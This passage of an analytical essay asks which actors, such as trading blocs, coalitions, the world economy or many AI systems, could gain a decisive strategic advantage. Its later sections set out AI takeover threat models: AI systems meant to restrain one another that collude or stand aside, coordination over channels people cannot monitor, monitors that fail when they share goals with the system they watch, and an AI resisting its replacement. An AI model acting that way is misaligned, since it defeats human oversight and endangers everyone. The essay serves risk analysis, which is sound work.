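These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose. The simulations drew λₓ evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five eighths of them assumed an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion and 82 did not. The gap therefore appeared in roughly 78 percent of the runs with an intelligence explosion and in between 5 and 6 percent of the 1,500 or so without one. In 80 of those 82 runs, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income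 in hardware.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses measures such as common standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of allied and neutral countries. The table shows how often the strongest version of each prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have had one.

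| | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denying the leader chips works better when it starts early. In the intelligence-explosion runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began while the leader's advantage was still small. This suggests that a coalition against a leader should form before the danger is obvious. But a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could hardly deny the leader chips unless it or an ally controlled part of the supply chain.

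The model leaves out such allies. Its two blocs are fixed, so members cannot change sides or secretly sell to the other bloc. It also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and always does what its owners intend. Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible if AI replaces labour imperfectly, but that changes in membership could either break up the leader's bloc or leave the follower with no one to trade with.

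### Nuclear rivals

Economic size does not protect a bloc from nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* counts a military advantage as decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence. It points out that the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing a major city. If a rival launched 300 warheads and a coalition's defences stopped 99 percent of them, three would still get through. That could deter even a coalition with 86 percent of world output, especially if its members didn't know whose cities would be hit.

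A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while the deterrent still works. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that a gradual lead gives losing states more time to see what is coming and intervene. This is a problem for Davidson's route to dominance, which he analyses without considering military responses. Rivals might attack a bloc that is outgrowing them even if it doesn't threaten them.

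Better security does not remove the danger. Rivals can keep up if their spies can steal the coalition's research, but if security prevents this, they may decide that force is their only remaining option. Moving all the work to a few secure sites also makes an attack easier, because rivals have fewer targets to destroy.

*The Manhattan Trap* treats the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In the paper's illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). A state should hold back if p is more than one in nine.

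That threshold is low because the paper assumes that a lone racer gains little, given the risks of war, losing control of the AI and losing its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to one half. A government confident it could avoid these dangers would therefore need to trust its rival much more before holding back.

### Reacting to an advantage that may not exist

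A participant in the 2019 discussion of Kokotajlo's argument imagined an AI system that was good only at nuclear strategy. Many companies might be able to build it, but only a state with a large arsenal could benefit. Another participant replied that the system might not have to work, since a war could start if leaders merely believed it would let them win.

*Demonstrating Restraint* warns that other states might take preventive action against the United States because they suspect it is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not such an advantage is possible. They might also wrongly believe that a coalition exists. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the work of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

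The United States could try to reassure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival. This may not require complete trust. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The rival's overall risk of losing its independence this way is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 percent. If American promises cut the 40 percent to 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 5 percent, which might be low enough to keep the rival from attacking.

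Such promises are difficult to make credible. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little if the country dominated the world, and a later president might have different aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival even if it wanted to.

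A coalition's promises are harder to trust than a single state's because more governments could change their minds. But if every member had to approve an attack, one member's refusal would be enough to prevent it. Rivals would lose that reassurance if the members handed control to a single command.

### When a coalition becomes one project

A coalition has become a single project once its members can't leave without giving up the chips, staff and models they need to compete.

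Five proposals differ in how close they come to this. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging Western developers. *The Manhattan Trap* discusses calls for a bloc of democracies that would build superintelligence first. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an agreement between the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2026, developers called for measures to pace AI development.

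The merger and the bloc have no agreed text, so their rows in the table are partly inference.

| Proposal | Who may join | Who decides | How others check compliance | What happens if a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged Western project | Western developers | Project leaders and the US government | Management and government oversight | It probably loses access to the shared chips and models |
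| Bloc of democracies | The United States and its allies | Member governments, with the United States in the lead | Export licences and customs checks | It can sell to outsiders again |
| *AI 2040* | The United States and China, then other countries | The United States and China | Chip tracking and audits of each other's data centres | The other side can disable or destroy chips added under the deal |
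| MIRI's draft | All countries | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections, spying and whistleblowers | It would presumably face export controls, and sanctions or stronger action if it pursued superintelligence |
| Developers' pacing plan | Frontier developers covered by the law | Governments | Outside tests and evaluators inside laboratories | It can't opt out of the law, but might move abroad |

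Forethought expects that merging Western AI projects into one would reduce racing between Western developers, but China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. The merged project would have fewer systems to protect, though each would be a more valuable target. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could later withdraw that permission. Separate developers have to keep selling their models or lose customers to one another.

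The bloc of democracies would remain a coalition as long as its members could take something valuable with them if they left. If the bloc had 55 percent of world output and a member with 6 percent joined the other side, it would be left with 49 percent against 51, and Davidson's equation would favour its rivals. A member with essential chip-making machines could do more damage by leaving than its share of output suggests. But if all the advanced AI were in American data centres, the allies might have little power over how the United States used it, and the bloc would be closer to an American project with foreign customers.

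*AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by one of the scenario's writers, says the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find about 98.5 percent of existing ones and move these to data centres that both could audit. Existing companies would continue to train models, but only up to a limit that both governments raised at the same time. Other countries would get access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but little or no vote.

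The plan includes safeguards against either side withdrawing. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's new chips. The United States might also build new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war. The remaining 1.5 percent of chips could support a secret project, but the AI Futures Project estimates that it would need more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

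Limits on AI would not be enough if the two economies grew at different rates. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the size of the American economy relative to China's would have increased by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine. Under the plan, the two countries would therefore also confine AI-driven growth to special zones that both could monitor.

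For most of the scenario, the two countries are a coalition, because each keeps its own companies and government. That changes around 2040, when they give AI systems they trust the final say over nuclear weapons and other matters of sovereignty. Human governments still make policy, but no leader can use the weapons against the AI systems' judgment. If those systems reliably settled disputes among themselves, the result might be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

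MIRI's draft international agreement would stop the most dangerous AI development instead of steering it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore want every country to take part. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

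The draft would also ban some research, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that the power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² after about four years and three months, so a developer could train it without approval. A country that left the agreement might also build superintelligence quickly with the chips it already had. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend the delay to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this, in order to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

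The United States and China would each have a veto in this arrangement. If they could reliably stop everyone else from building superintelligence, they would jointly hold enormous power that neither could exercise alone. They might eventually become partners in a single project, since one possible condition for lifting the ban is a globally monitored programme to develop AI.

### Pacing agreements and competition law

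In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

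If this waiting period were voluntary, developers would have a strong reason to cheat. A company that skipped one waiting period while its rivals complied would gain two or three months on them, far longer than the eight days that Anthropic's record score stood in November 2026.

A voluntary agreement might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. Rivals that agreed to delay their products could violate both, even if their aim was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe work. Developers could more easily defend common testing standards or an exchange of safety findings, as long as they did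 not use them to fix prices or limit output.

American courts generally protect companies that jointly lobby for a law, so developers take less legal risk by asking Congress for a waiting period than by agreeing on one themselves. Such a law might still favour them over smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

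Competition law has its own test for when several organisations count as one. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the league's teams could be liable for conspiring with one another when they jointly licensed their trademarks, because each team remained an independent centre of decision-making. Five AI developers that agreed to slow down would probably count as separate actors for the same reason. Competition authorities could try to block a merger of the five, but a merged company could slow its research without having to reach an agreement with anyone else.

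## The world economy as a candidate

If a coalition kept admitting members, it would eventually include nearly everyone who works, buys or sells. Christiano expected a coalition against a leading AI project to be about that broad from the start. He thought the most obvious changes would be a smaller share of income for workers and more unequal wages.

A commenter in the same discussion replied that the balance of power might change far more than that. If AI made the world much richer, companies such as Google, OpenAI and the chip manufacturer TSMC might grow 50 times as much as a typical company. Suppose that firms like these start with 1 percent of the world's revenue, and that theirs grows a hundredfold while everyone else's doubles. Their share becomes:

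100 × 1 ÷ (100 × 1 + 2 × 99) = 100 ÷ 298, or about 34 percent

The commenter added that one member of OpenAI's board might then have more control over the future than any company director has today. Christiano could still be right that the coalition would consist of the same kinds of firms continuing to trade with one another, but a handful of boards would direct a third of the business.

### Prices without a plan

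The world economy contains every factory, farm and data centre, so it has all the resources a conqueror could need. The people in it also coordinate without anyone in charge. If a large copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, cable makers switch to aluminium, and scrap dealers strip old buildings for copper, even if none of them knows about the flood. This looks a little like the flexibility that Pettit requires of a group agent, because people respond sensibly to something nobody planned for.

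Prices determine how much copper goes into cables, given what people want and can afford, but they can't determine whether the world should build superintelligence or whom it should fight. The economy has no meeting or office where a plan for the whole could be adopted, and nobody who could negotiate with a rival on its behalf.

The economy also does badly on the other tests of a strategic unit. Its members have no common goal, since competing firms want each other's customers. They keep their contracts partly because states enforce them through courts. They also would not stay united against an opponent with money. If an AI project set out to take over the world, suppliers would sell it chips and electricity for as long as it paid and no government stopped them.

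The world economy also has almost nobody outside it to dominate. A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage over somebody, and even a hostile AI project is part of the economy if it buys its electricity from others. Part of the economy, such as a trading bloc, can dominate the rest, but the candidate is then the bloc rather than the world economy.

### What Kokotajlo's criterion measures

Kokotajlo was reluctant to call the economy a project because almost everyone is part of it, whereas only a few people would control even a broad coalition. This compares membership of the economy with control of the coalition, but a fair comparison would count the people in control of each. A broad coalition might include hundreds of millions of employees, taxpayers or soldiers, and a fairly small number of people might have great influence over the economy.

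Kokotajlo's criterion does not test whether a group can act as one agent. Suppose a company has 1,000 shareholders, and one of them owns 51 percent of the votes. All 1,000 take part, but the majority owner decides the outcome. If they all had equal votes, it would take 501 of them to pass a resolution. The company could act as one agent either way, because it has a procedure that turns votes into decisions. Ten warlords who control a country between them may have no such procedure, although there are only ten of them.

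It doesn't test fairness either, since the majority shareholder might treat the others generously, and small shareholders who together hold a majority might cheat the rest.

Kokotajlo's criterion measures how widely people share control. It gives the right answer for today's economy because control is so scattered that nobody can commit the whole economy to a plan. But control could become concentrated without anyone gaining that ability. If a few boards came to direct most of the world's business, the economy would look much more like a project by this criterion, even if the boards were bitter rivals with no way to choose between their plans.

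### Firms that come to share one goal

Firms that each want to maximise their own profit do not share a goal, any more than two travellers who both want the last seat on a plane. To share a goal, the firms would all have to want the same outcome, whoever brought it about, such as the greatest possible industrial output.

In 2023, AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a scenario similar to the world economy gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In their "production web", competition pushes companies to automate and to deal with other automated companies because they complete trades faster. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

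In an earlier exchange with Critch, Christiano asked why any company would pursue output for its own sake if its AI systems did what the shareholders wanted. Critch answered that each board would find that regular meetings with its automated chief executive slowed the company relative to its rivals. The board would tell the system to carry on without the meetings, even if the system warned that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards would fail to agree on it. The companies would behave as if they valued output above everything else, because those that behaved differently would lose business.

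The commenter tkgilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, calls such processes "agent-agnostic", meaning that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than facts about particular firms do.

Such a production web would be hard to break up. If a government closed one automated steel company, the price of steel would rise and another company would expand. But the web could not change course. If the government offered to leave all the factories alone in return for the companies no longer draining the rivers, every company might gain, but none could accept the deal on behalf of the others. A strategic unit could accept it, or pretend to, so the web fails the test of being able to decide, even though it passes the test of surviving an attack.

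The market could become a single agent if the firms really valued total output and their AI systems could make one another reliable promises. The firms could then set up a procedure for making joint decisions, and they would become a coalition that excluded the rest of humanity. Bostrom's looser concept of a singleton might not require that procedure. An investor who bought a majority of every firm could also turn the market into a single agent, but the investor would then hold the advantage.

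### An economy that drifts away from people

People could lose control of the economy even if firms don't share a goal. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but someone helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants can't rely on trial and error, because there is no quick result to check. Machine learning helps much more with goals that are easy to measure.

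Companies, for example, use profit as a measure of how much they do for their customers. As their AI systems get better at raising profit, more of it may come from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people notice and correct such problems at first. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

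He also describes a "bang", in which training might produce AI systems that seek influence, because such systems have a good reason to perform well in training. Once society depends on enough of them, a war or a cyberattack could set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. Military leaders might find that automated forces ignore their orders. The "whimper" requires only systems that are very good at pursuing the wrong measure, whether or not they seek influence.

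*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American output goes to workers, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Consumers can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and most consumers pay for it with their own wages. If AI does the work, workers lose those wages, and firms have less reason to produce what people want.

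Governments may change in a similar way. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, but one funded by oil can more easily ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect to oil revenue. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Disempowerment can be relative, in which case people stay rich but lose influence, or absolute, in which case they struggle to meet basic needs. A simple calculation shows how the first could turn into the second. Suppose people receive all income today, the amount of land is fixed, and people and AI-run firms spend the same fraction of their income on land. People's share of the land then equals their share of income.

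| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People's income | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| People's share of land | 100% | 30% | 3% |

Between the second and third columns, people's income stays the same but land becomes ten times as expensive. They might have plenty of cheap entertainment but too little farmland to feed themselves, even though no AI system has attacked anyone.

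Early trends could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

### Ownership, resistance and good advice

The table leaves out who owns the AI-run firms. If people own them, and the AI systems do what their owners want, the other 97 percent of income also belongs to people, who can spend it on farmland. Someone who knows nothing about investing could have an AI adviser invest for them. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument therefore think it holds only if AI systems pursue goals of their own or if a few people end up owning nearly everything, in which case those people are the winners.

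Defenders reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone with a job can rebuild lost savings, but someone who lives entirely on dividends cannot. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

People can also keep formal control after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has little say in how the government spends them. But one critic pointed out that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side beheaded one and overthrew another, and the American colonies left after a war. The example fits a violent AI takeover at least as well as a gradual one.

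The objection about ownership shows that automation by itself need not make people poor, but it is less reassuring about whether they would keep control. A shareholder can receive a large dividend from a company without understanding what it does or being able to change what it does if it becomes dangerous.

People might also resist long before they lost control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and more recently unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI use. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, because their institutions differ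 so much.

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but weaker reasons to expect people to keep control. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Differences between countries may not help much either if the cautious ones fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might end up being those whose people have the least power.

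*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight ways in which people could permanently lose power even if they knew how to build AI systems that could be shut down and that broadly did what their users wanted. Honest AI advisers might warn everyone in time, but people could still be tempted to ignore them. For example, a ruler might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards, and rivals who refused similar bargains might not survive that long.

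### Losing control without a winner

People can lose control of something without anyone else gaining it. Suppose ten companies each decide whether to have humans review their AI systems' decisions. A company that stops the reviews earns an extra $3 billion a year, but the resulting mistakes cost each of the ten companies, itself included, $0.5 billion a year. Stopping gains it $2.5 billion a year, whatever the others do. But if all ten stop, each ends up $2 billion a year worse off (3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2). No company has gained an advantage over the others, and none could have prevented the result alone.

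*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, likewise treats gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event behind it. Humanity faces no stronger opponent in such a case and could still choose a different outcome if everyone cooperated, but nobody can organise that cooperation.

Probably no group today has enough control over the world to choose a plan for it. People have scattered influence through voting, striking, refusing orders and deciding what to buy. They could lose much of this influence without anyone else gaining that control.

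If nobody opposed them, people could in principle agree later to switch off the AI systems. Dependence on the systems might prevent this, because a shutdown could kill more people than it saved if automated farms and power stations were keeping everyone alive. An agent that emerged later and fought back could also prevent it. Christiano has since written that AI systems that seek power against human wishes are the main way the problem would become permanent. He thinks an AI takeover by force could follow within roughly a year of people losing the ability to steer society.

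The drift may therefore be an early stage of a takeover by a particular actor. A government that watched only for an actor with a decisive strategic advantage might not find one until its citizens had lost most of their means of resisting.

### What steering a whole economy would take

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing income from AI, limiting what AI systems may own, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. In the example of the ten companies, a tax of more than $2.5 billion a year on any company that stopped its reviews would remove the incentive to stop, but the tax would have to apply to all ten. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

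A company can reduce its taxes by moving abroad. Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion a year in a country that taxes it at 50 percent, and another country would tax it at 10 percent. The company would save $40 billion a year by moving. Even if the move cost $100 billion, it would pay for itself in two and a half years.

To stop this, a tax collector could control something the company needs wherever it goes, such as advanced chips, and cut off anyone who refused to pay. However, control of chips is mainly a power to stop things. It can keep a data centre from opening, but it can't direct the rest of the economy towards growing food or employing people without taxes and subsidies.

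The collector would also have to enforce its rules on governments, including some with nuclear weapons, since a country might shelter companies that didn't pay or build its own chip factories. A body that could tax everyone, cut off essential supplies and overcome any state that resisted would have the main powers that Bostrom attributes to a singleton. It could choose a plan and carry it out against opposition, so the body, rather than the economy it controlled, would be the agent. To acquire those powers, it would need either a decisive strategic advantage or the consent of every government strong enough to refuse.

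A singleton could govern the economy without managing every factory. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. He also suggests that a singleton could change which kinds of agents prosper, to keep competition from leading to terrible results. In an automated economy, it might make firms that keep people in charge more profitable than firms that don't.

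If the body turned bad, there would be no other country to flee to or learn from, and no rival that could overtake it. Even a well-meant tax could leave citizens dependent for their income on a government that no longer needs income from them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this happens when a government lives on the proceeds of AI and distributes them to its citizens.

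## Many AI systems: one agent or a coalition

If an automated economy produced an actor strong enough to take over, that actor could be a set of AI systems, perhaps millions, working for different owners, rather than a company or a government. Such a set could be one agent, a coalition, or a crowd that happens to act alike, and different precautions would work against each.

### Four kinds of advantage

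In 2024 Carlsmith described four situations in which AI systems would have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, roughly meaning that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He was examining the claim that developers must get AI right on the "first critical try". Until AI systems have this advantage, a takeover attempt would fail, but after that people are safe only if the systems choose not to make one.

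| Advantage | Who could take over | What would lead to disaster | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Coordination | Several AI agents that are able to coordinate | They all try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, or stop them from coordinating |
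| Short-term correlation | Several AI agents that seek power at about the same time, with or without coordination | They all choose to do so within a short period | Harder: preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AI agents that seek power over a longer period, with or without coordination | They all choose to do so within that longer period | Notice and correct each attempt before the others add to it |

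Carlsmith admits that the two kinds of correlation stretch the term, because systems that don't coordinate may have no common strategy.

What counts as a short period depends on how quickly people can recover. Suppose that AI systems run a country's power grid, its banks and its military supplies, and that the country can survive the loss of any two but not all three. If the systems rebel a few days apart, the country is soon without all three. If they rebel six months apart and people need two months to regain control of each, the country never loses more than one at a time. But if each recovery takes 18 months, the country still ends up without all three. Carlsmith thinks a long-term correlation advantage is easier to prevent than a short-term one, but more worrying if it exists, because the systems' choices don't have to match so closely in time.

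Correlation can make a disaster much more likely even if no single system becomes more dangerous. In the earlier example of five developers, any three have enough advanced AI between them for a takeover. Suppose each developer's AI has a 10 percent chance of seeking power during some dangerous period. If the five chances are independent, the probability that at least three seek power is about 0.9 percent. If all five developers run the same model and its copies always make the same choice, the probability is 10 percent.

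Carlsmith thinks many systems are unlikely to seek power at exactly the same moment without coordinating. A commenter replied that almost any outside event could serve as a signal if enough systems were waiting for one. A war or a large cyberattack would be an obvious candidate, and would also distract people.

### Using AI systems to restrain one another

One way to prevent a unilateral advantage is to have other AI systems oppose any system that tries to take over. Carlsmith argues that this may create a coordination advantage instead:

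1. At some point, developers build an AI agent, A, that could take over the world unless other powerful AI agents opposed it.
2. People therefore rely on agents B, C and D to restrain A.
3. If B, C and D joined A, nothing else would be strong enough to stop them.
4. The four agents could therefore take over if they were able to coordinate.

B, C and D might only have to stand aside, since by the first step A can then take over. Standing aside takes less planning than a joint attack.

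The condition in the last step matters, because B, C and D might be able to restrain A without being able to conspire with it. They might need a way to communicate that people could not monitor or understand, and they might not have one. They would also need a reason to trust A. If A could rule alone once the others stood aside, it could break its promises to them, as the Spaniards did with their local allies in Mexico and Peru.

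Carlsmith thinks the first step will probably come true if AI development continues unabated. He considers research on how AI systems coordinate to be neglected, and suggests that preventing coordination could be an important line of defence while systems are only somewhat more capable than people. He is less hopeful about highly superintelligent systems, especially where people can't follow what they are doing.

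One reader objected that we can't predict the behaviour of future AI systems by pure reasoning. Someone in the 1950s might have been alarmed to learn that everyone would one day rely on an AI assistant for directions, yet nobody worries that copies of Apple's Siri will conspire to send people the wrong way. Another participant replied that Siri can't coordinate in any threatening way, but conceded that by the time AI systems can coordinate well enough to take over, people may understand them well enough not to worry.

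### Carlsmith's rule for counting agents

To tell a unilateral advantage from a coordination advantage, we need a way to count agents. Carlsmith tends to treat running copies of an AI, known as instances, as a single agent if they share a lineage, or causal history, and work towards the same impartially specified outcome, meaning one that each of them wants no matter who brings it about.

Copies of the same weights can meet these conditions, as can updated versions that keep the same goals and new systems that older ones train to have those goals. Systems from different laboratories that happen to have similar goals do not meet them, and neither do copies that each care about what happens to their own instance.

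Carlsmith illustrates this with clones. A selfish person's clone would be a separate agent, since each would want the same house and money for itself. A perfectly altruistic person's clone would count as the same agent, because both would want the same things for the world. However, an altruistic friend with identical values would still be a separate agent.

The condition about lineage is harder to justify than the one about goals. Two systems from different laboratories that aimed for exactly the same outcome would have as much reason to help each other as two copies. But copies have better grounds for trust, because a system that knows its own goals can infer those of an exact copy. It would have to find out the goals of an unrelated system, which might lie about them.

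### A psychological rule

Arbel and colleagues needed a way to count AI agents so that the law could deter them. In their terms, "thin" identification means tracing an AI system's action to a responsible human, and "thick" identification means picking out the AI agents themselves, each with its own coherent goals.

They explain why goals matter with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. Now suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to everything Betty does, and may give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first version and as one in the second.

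Arbel and colleagues distinguish one agent from another by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. They take this approach from the philosopher John Locke, who held that mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact in the way that mental states do. For example, the belief that a router is badly placed and the desire for faster internet belong to one agent if together they would lead it to move the router. The agent need not be conscious or stay in one place, which makes the approach easier to apply to AI, because a single conversation with a model can involve chips on several continents.

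This rule and Carlsmith's can disagree about copies that never communicate. Suppose two copies of a model both want forest fires put out, no matter who does it. One knows where a fire has started, and the other controls the only aircraft nearby. They share a goal and a lineage, so Carlsmith would count them as one agent. But the first copy's belief and the second copy's desire can't combine to launch the aircraft, so on Locke's account they are two. The story of the twins suggests a looser reading, since what Anna and Betty want is enough to make them count as one. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the bundles in a swarm of copies is very difficult.

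### Four cases

The table applies both rules to four cases.

| Case | Carlsmith's rule | Psychological rule | Effect on the type of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeen copies spawned for one task | One agent if each wants the task done by anyone, seventeen if each wants to do it itself | One if they pool what they know and plan together, probably seventeen if they work alone | None in practice while they work as a team |
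| One model that serves rival companies | One agent if the copies share an impartial goal, many if each wants its own client to win | Many, unless information passes between the copies | Can turn many apparent competitors into one agent |
| A successor trained by its predecessor | One agent if the goals survive the training | Unclear, because the rule does not settle how much an agent can change | Matters only if both are running |
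| A system designed jointly by two rival AIs | A new agent if it pursues a compromise | A new agent | Turns a coordination advantage into a unilateral one |

Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection. Seventeen copies working on a router can't take over the world, but a million copies working on something else might. If the million shared one goal, pooled their information and never betrayed one another, calling them one agent or a perfectly united coalition would make no practical difference. The distinction would matter if somebody cut off communication between them. Any plan that required the copies to exchange information would be disrupted, but they would still want the same outcome and might still act alike, in which case they would keep the advantage of correlated action without being able to coordinate.

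The case of the rival companies resembles the one in which Grace doubted that an AI program would be a strategic unit. Whether copies of a model act as one agent depends largely on their goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The copies might fight over the booking, or both might be fairly content if anyone flew anywhere. Similarly, copies that work for two competing banks might have beating each other as their ultimate goal, in which case they could take over only by forming a coalition. But if serving the banks were a means to some goal that all the copies shared, Carlsmith's rule would count them as a single agent, which might have a unilateral advantage in a world that seemed to have dozens of competing AI systems. A bank that hired a second company to check its AI's work would gain little if the second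 company used the same model.

Training a successor is risky for an AI system that wants its goals to survive. If the successor inherits those goals, Carlsmith counts the two systems as the same agent. If it ends up with different goals, they are two agents, and the older one may have reason to resist its replacement. The distinction matters when a developer uses the older system to monitor the newer one, because monitoring offers some protection if the two are rivals but very little if they share goals. The distinction doesn't matter if the developer has already retired the older system, because only the successor can then take over.

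Suppose that two rival AI systems each control 30 percent of the world's advanced AI and that a takeover requires 60 percent. They could take over together, but neither trusts the other, so they design a third system to pursue a compromise between their goals and give it control of everything they have. Until the handover, people could break up the coalition by offering one rival a better deal. This no longer works afterwards because the third system is a single agent.

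This case also reveals a problem with Carlsmith's rule. Suppose the two rivals, A and B, come from different laboratories but happen to want the same impartial outcome, and they train a joint successor, C, to want it too. Under the rule, A and C are one agent because A trained C to share its goal, and B and C are one agent for the same reason. But A and B are two agents because they have no common lineage. If each is the same agent as C, they should be the same agent as each other. We could avoid the contradiction by saying that C merges the two lineages, but then A and B would become one agent merely by training a third system. Carlsmith says he has not worked out the rule in detail, and that most of his discussion would still hold under a different way of counting.

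### Companies that make counting unnecessary

Arbel and colleagues propose A-corps, companies that humans would own and AI systems would run. These would let courts avoid most of these puzzles. In the example of the home internet connection, the original assistant would hold the company's master key and could use it to let one copy inspect the network settings without changing them and another spend up to $100. A supplier would check the copy's digital credential and would not need to know whether the seventeen copies were one agent. If a copy broke into a neighbour's network, investigators could trace the credential to the A-corp and its human owner.

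Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to require A-corps for AI systems that deal with the public. Customers may prefer to deal with a registered company, but someone hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, and criminals may prefer a partner nobody can identify.

However, a register of A-corps would count companies, which might not correspond to separate agents. If copies of one model ran a hundred A-corps and did not care which of them achieved their common goal, dissolving one would do little to deter the other ninety-nine. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the cost of registering and funding new companies would discourage AI systems from creating too many. That cost may deter an assistant that fixes routers, but it would be trivial for an agent that hoped to take over the world. Fines would not deter such an agent either if it expected to control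 the courts.

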